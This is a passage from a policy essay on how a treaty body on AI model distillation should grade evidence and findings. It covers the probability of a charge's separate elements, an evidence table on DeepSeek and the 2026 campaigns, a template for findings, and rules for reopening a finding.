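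The accuser's explanation is the most probable of the four, so someone who chose the best explanation would accept it. But the state is innocent under the other three, which together have a probability of 52%.

#### The case for judging the whole

A state is harmed by a false finding if any one element is false, so what matters is the probability that the whole charge is true. Judging each element separately also makes the result depend on how the clause is drafted. If negotiators merged the three elements into one, "the state is responsible for training on outputs that its laboratory obtained", the same evidence would give a probability of 48% and the accuser would lose. They could instead help accusers by splitting the clause into smaller elements, each easy to prove, without changing what it prohibits.

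The conjunction paradox arises only if a legal system lets an accuser win by proving each element separately but also requires the whole charge to be probable enough. A treaty can avoid the paradox by adopting only one of these rules. For a finding of violation, it should apply the standard of proof to the whole charge, because condemning a state that is probably innocent is worse than making an accuser gather more evidence. Negotiators who think this is too strict should openly lower the threshold.

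The assessors should still publish a conclusion on each element. In the invented case, they could find, with a combined probability of 81%, that the laboratory obtained the outputs and trained on them, but decline to hold the state responsible. That finding would help the provider and could lead to an inspection.

### What the public record reaches

The table below grades how well the published evidence would support a finding of violation if the ban had been in force. "Reasonable grounds" is the standard the OPCW team used in Syria. The grades are judgements about the published evidence only, and the governments and companies may hold more.

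| Element | DeepSeek's training of R1, by January 2025 | Campaigns reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges took place | Reasonable grounds. Missing: dated logs and a count of exchanges before R1's release | Reasonable grounds, close to clear and convincing. Missing: logs that neutral examiners have checked |
| The laboratory was behind them | Reasonable grounds. Missing: the records that led investigators to DeepSeek | Reasonable grounds, strongest for Moonshot. Missing: the metadata that providers cite |
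| Outputs entered training | No standard reached for deliberate use. Missing: R1's training data, and a list of teachers that existed in time | Reasonable grounds for Moonshot and Z.AI, borderline for the others. Missing: training records, registered tests and the identity of unnamed sources |
| Amount or effect | No standard reached. Missing: a count for the period, and a comparison model trained without the outputs | Reasonable grounds for a large number of exchanges, none for the gains. Missing: how much usable output each laboratory received |
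| State responsibility | No standard reached. Missing: an order, contract or funding condition | No standard reached. Missing: the same |
| Whole charge | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The evidence that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models before R1 comes mostly from OpenAI. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it investigated. OpenAI's February 2026 memo, which Just Security also describes, accused DeepSeek employees of bypassing OpenAI's access restrictions and harvesting outputs, but assessors would need to know how much of this happened before R1 came out. Because both accusations come from OpenAI, they should probably count as one item of evidence.

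On R1's training, assessors would have to weigh the agencies' unsupported statement against DeepSeek's specific denial. The agencies date the campaign from "at least late 2024", and R1 came out in January 2025, so DeepSeek would have had at most a few months to collect the data and use it, which is feasible for post-training. But most of the American models on the agencies' list did not exist yet, and other laboratories' replications suggest that DeepSeek did not need the outputs.

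Evidence of training is better for the 2026 campaigns because some of it may come from people close to the accused companies. The Business Times carried a Reuters report in November that Z.AI had missed the planned release of GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter said safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Such safeguards would delay a model only if its developer had been relying on the outputs. However, this explanation comes from one anonymous person, and a model with roughly three trillion parameters could be late for many reasons.

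Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Reuters also found Moonshot had started to distil Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Together with the two providers' accounts, this is enough for reasonable grounds. It does not show that Moonshot used distilled data for every model. In July the company denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and the requests that peaked on 24 and 25 July can hardly have helped to train K3, which was already under discussion. They could have helped to train K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October.

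No cell reaches "clear and convincing". IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the alleged Astra campaigns. The same is true of the other campaigns. The amount is especially uncertain in OpenAI's post, because the 16,000 requests it reports come to about four per user and, as Tom's Hardware notes, OpenAI gave no success rate.

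The accused companies' silence does not fill these gaps. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory. Assessors could draw an adverse inference only if a company refused to answer a specific request from them.

The state row would be somewhat stronger under a duty to prevent. There are reasonable grounds to believe that the Chinese government has known of the American concern since the Chengdu talks of July 2026, but there is almost no public evidence of what it did next.

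### A template for the finding

The assessors should keep the arithmetic in their working papers, where it can expose double-counting or a conclusion that depends on the starting figure. Publishing "81%" would imply a precision that they don't have. The finding itself should set out, for each element, the conclusion, the evidence relied on and the contrary evidence. For the invented case it might read:

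| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Charge | Laboratory L trained version 2 of its model on Teacher T's outputs, obtained under false identities from March to June, and State B is responsible |
| Exchanges and laboratory | **Conclusion:** clear and convincing evidence. **Relied on:** logs that neutral examiners checked against payment records. **Contrary:** some of the accounts also served unrelated customers |
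| Training | **Conclusion:** clear and convincing evidence. **Relied on:** the content of the requests and a registered behavioural test. **Contrary:** L's programmers sent some of the requests |
| State responsibility | **Conclusion:** reasonable grounds, if the other elements are true. **Relied on:** a funding agreement that required L to match T's abilities by June. **Contrary:** the agreement does not mention distillation |
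| Shared origins | The accuser's government report rests on the provider's logs, so the assessors gave it no separate weight |
| Dissent | One of five assessors considers training unresolved, because L's own larger model could explain the test result |
| Grade | Unresolved question as to State B |

The assessors should vote on the whole charge as well as on each element, because every element can win a majority even when all the assessors reject the charge. Suppose that, of three assessors, Anna doubts only that the laboratory obtained the outputs, Boris doubts only that it trained on them, and Chen doubts only that the state is responsible. Each element passes by two votes to one, but all three assessors would reject the charge.

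Dissenters should say which item of evidence they weigh differently and what would change their minds. The accused state then knows what to produce, and a later panel can check whether the missing evidence has been found. The finding should also avoid "consistent with" and unexplained words such as "likely", because a reader cannot tell which standard of proof they refer to.

#### What follows from each grade

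The body should record an **unresolved question** when the evidence neither establishes nor excludes the charge. It may then ask the accused state for information and require the laboratory to preserve named files, but it should not describe the state as in breach. The question should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the accuser produces new evidence. Otherwise a government could keep a competitor under suspicion indefinitely with an accusation it never had to prove. If the evidence excludes the charge, for instance because the training run ended before the exchanges began, the body should say so and dismiss the charge.

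The body can order an inspection once it finds reasonable grounds on access and training, even if the state's responsibility is still unresolved. In the invented case, inspectors could go to Laboratory L and look for the funding agreement's annexes and any instructions from officials. The finding also gives the government formal notice, so if it has a duty of prevention, it would have to investigate and report what it did. There should be no sanctions at this stage.

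A finding of violation requires clear and convincing evidence for the whole charge. The state would then have to end the conduct and give a dated account of how it did so. The remedy depends on what the laboratory has already released. The laboratory can delete a dataset or withdraw an online service, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the body might have to accept a payment or a delay to the next release instead. Any sanctions should end when inspectors confirm that the state has complied.

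### Reopening a finding

A finding has to be stable enough for states to act on, but new evidence may undermine it. The International Court's Statute allows a state to seek revision of a judgment only if it discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew at the time, and its ignorance was not due to negligence. It must apply within six months of the discovery and ten years of the judgment. Sakib Softic, who had represented Bosnia against Serbia, applied for revision of the 2007 judgment days before the ten years ran out. The Court took no action because Bosnia's authorities had not decided, on behalf of the state, to request revision. A distillation treaty should therefore specify which office can apply on a state's behalf.

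Those conditions suit a finding of violation, with one change. The accused state should not lose its right to revision merely because the accuser concealed the decisive fact for more than ten years. The lower grades record only what the evidence showed on a particular date, so any relevant new evidence should be enough to revisit them. In July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled the company's models, and by the end of September OpenAI had attributed a cluster of users to people associated with Moonshot. That new evidence would have justified revisiting a July finding that left the question unresolved.

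Closing a file should not prevent a new inquiry. The IAEA's board closed its consideration of Iran's past nuclear-weapons work in December 2015. In 2018 Israel revealed documents taken from an Iranian archive, and in 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at an undeclared site near Tehran. The agency pursued both as new questions about undeclared material.

The treaty should list events that automatically trigger a review. These could include a provider's logs failing to match their deposited hashes, a watermark key being found to flag innocent models, or an accuser withdrawing or correcting a date on which the finding relied. The list should also include the discovery that two items of evidence share a source. If the body found a violation at 93% and later learned that the second item of evidence had come from the provider's logs, the probability would return to 71%. The body would have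 to withdraw the finding, lift any sanctions, downgrade the charge to reasonable grounds, and publish the reason as prominently as the original accusation.
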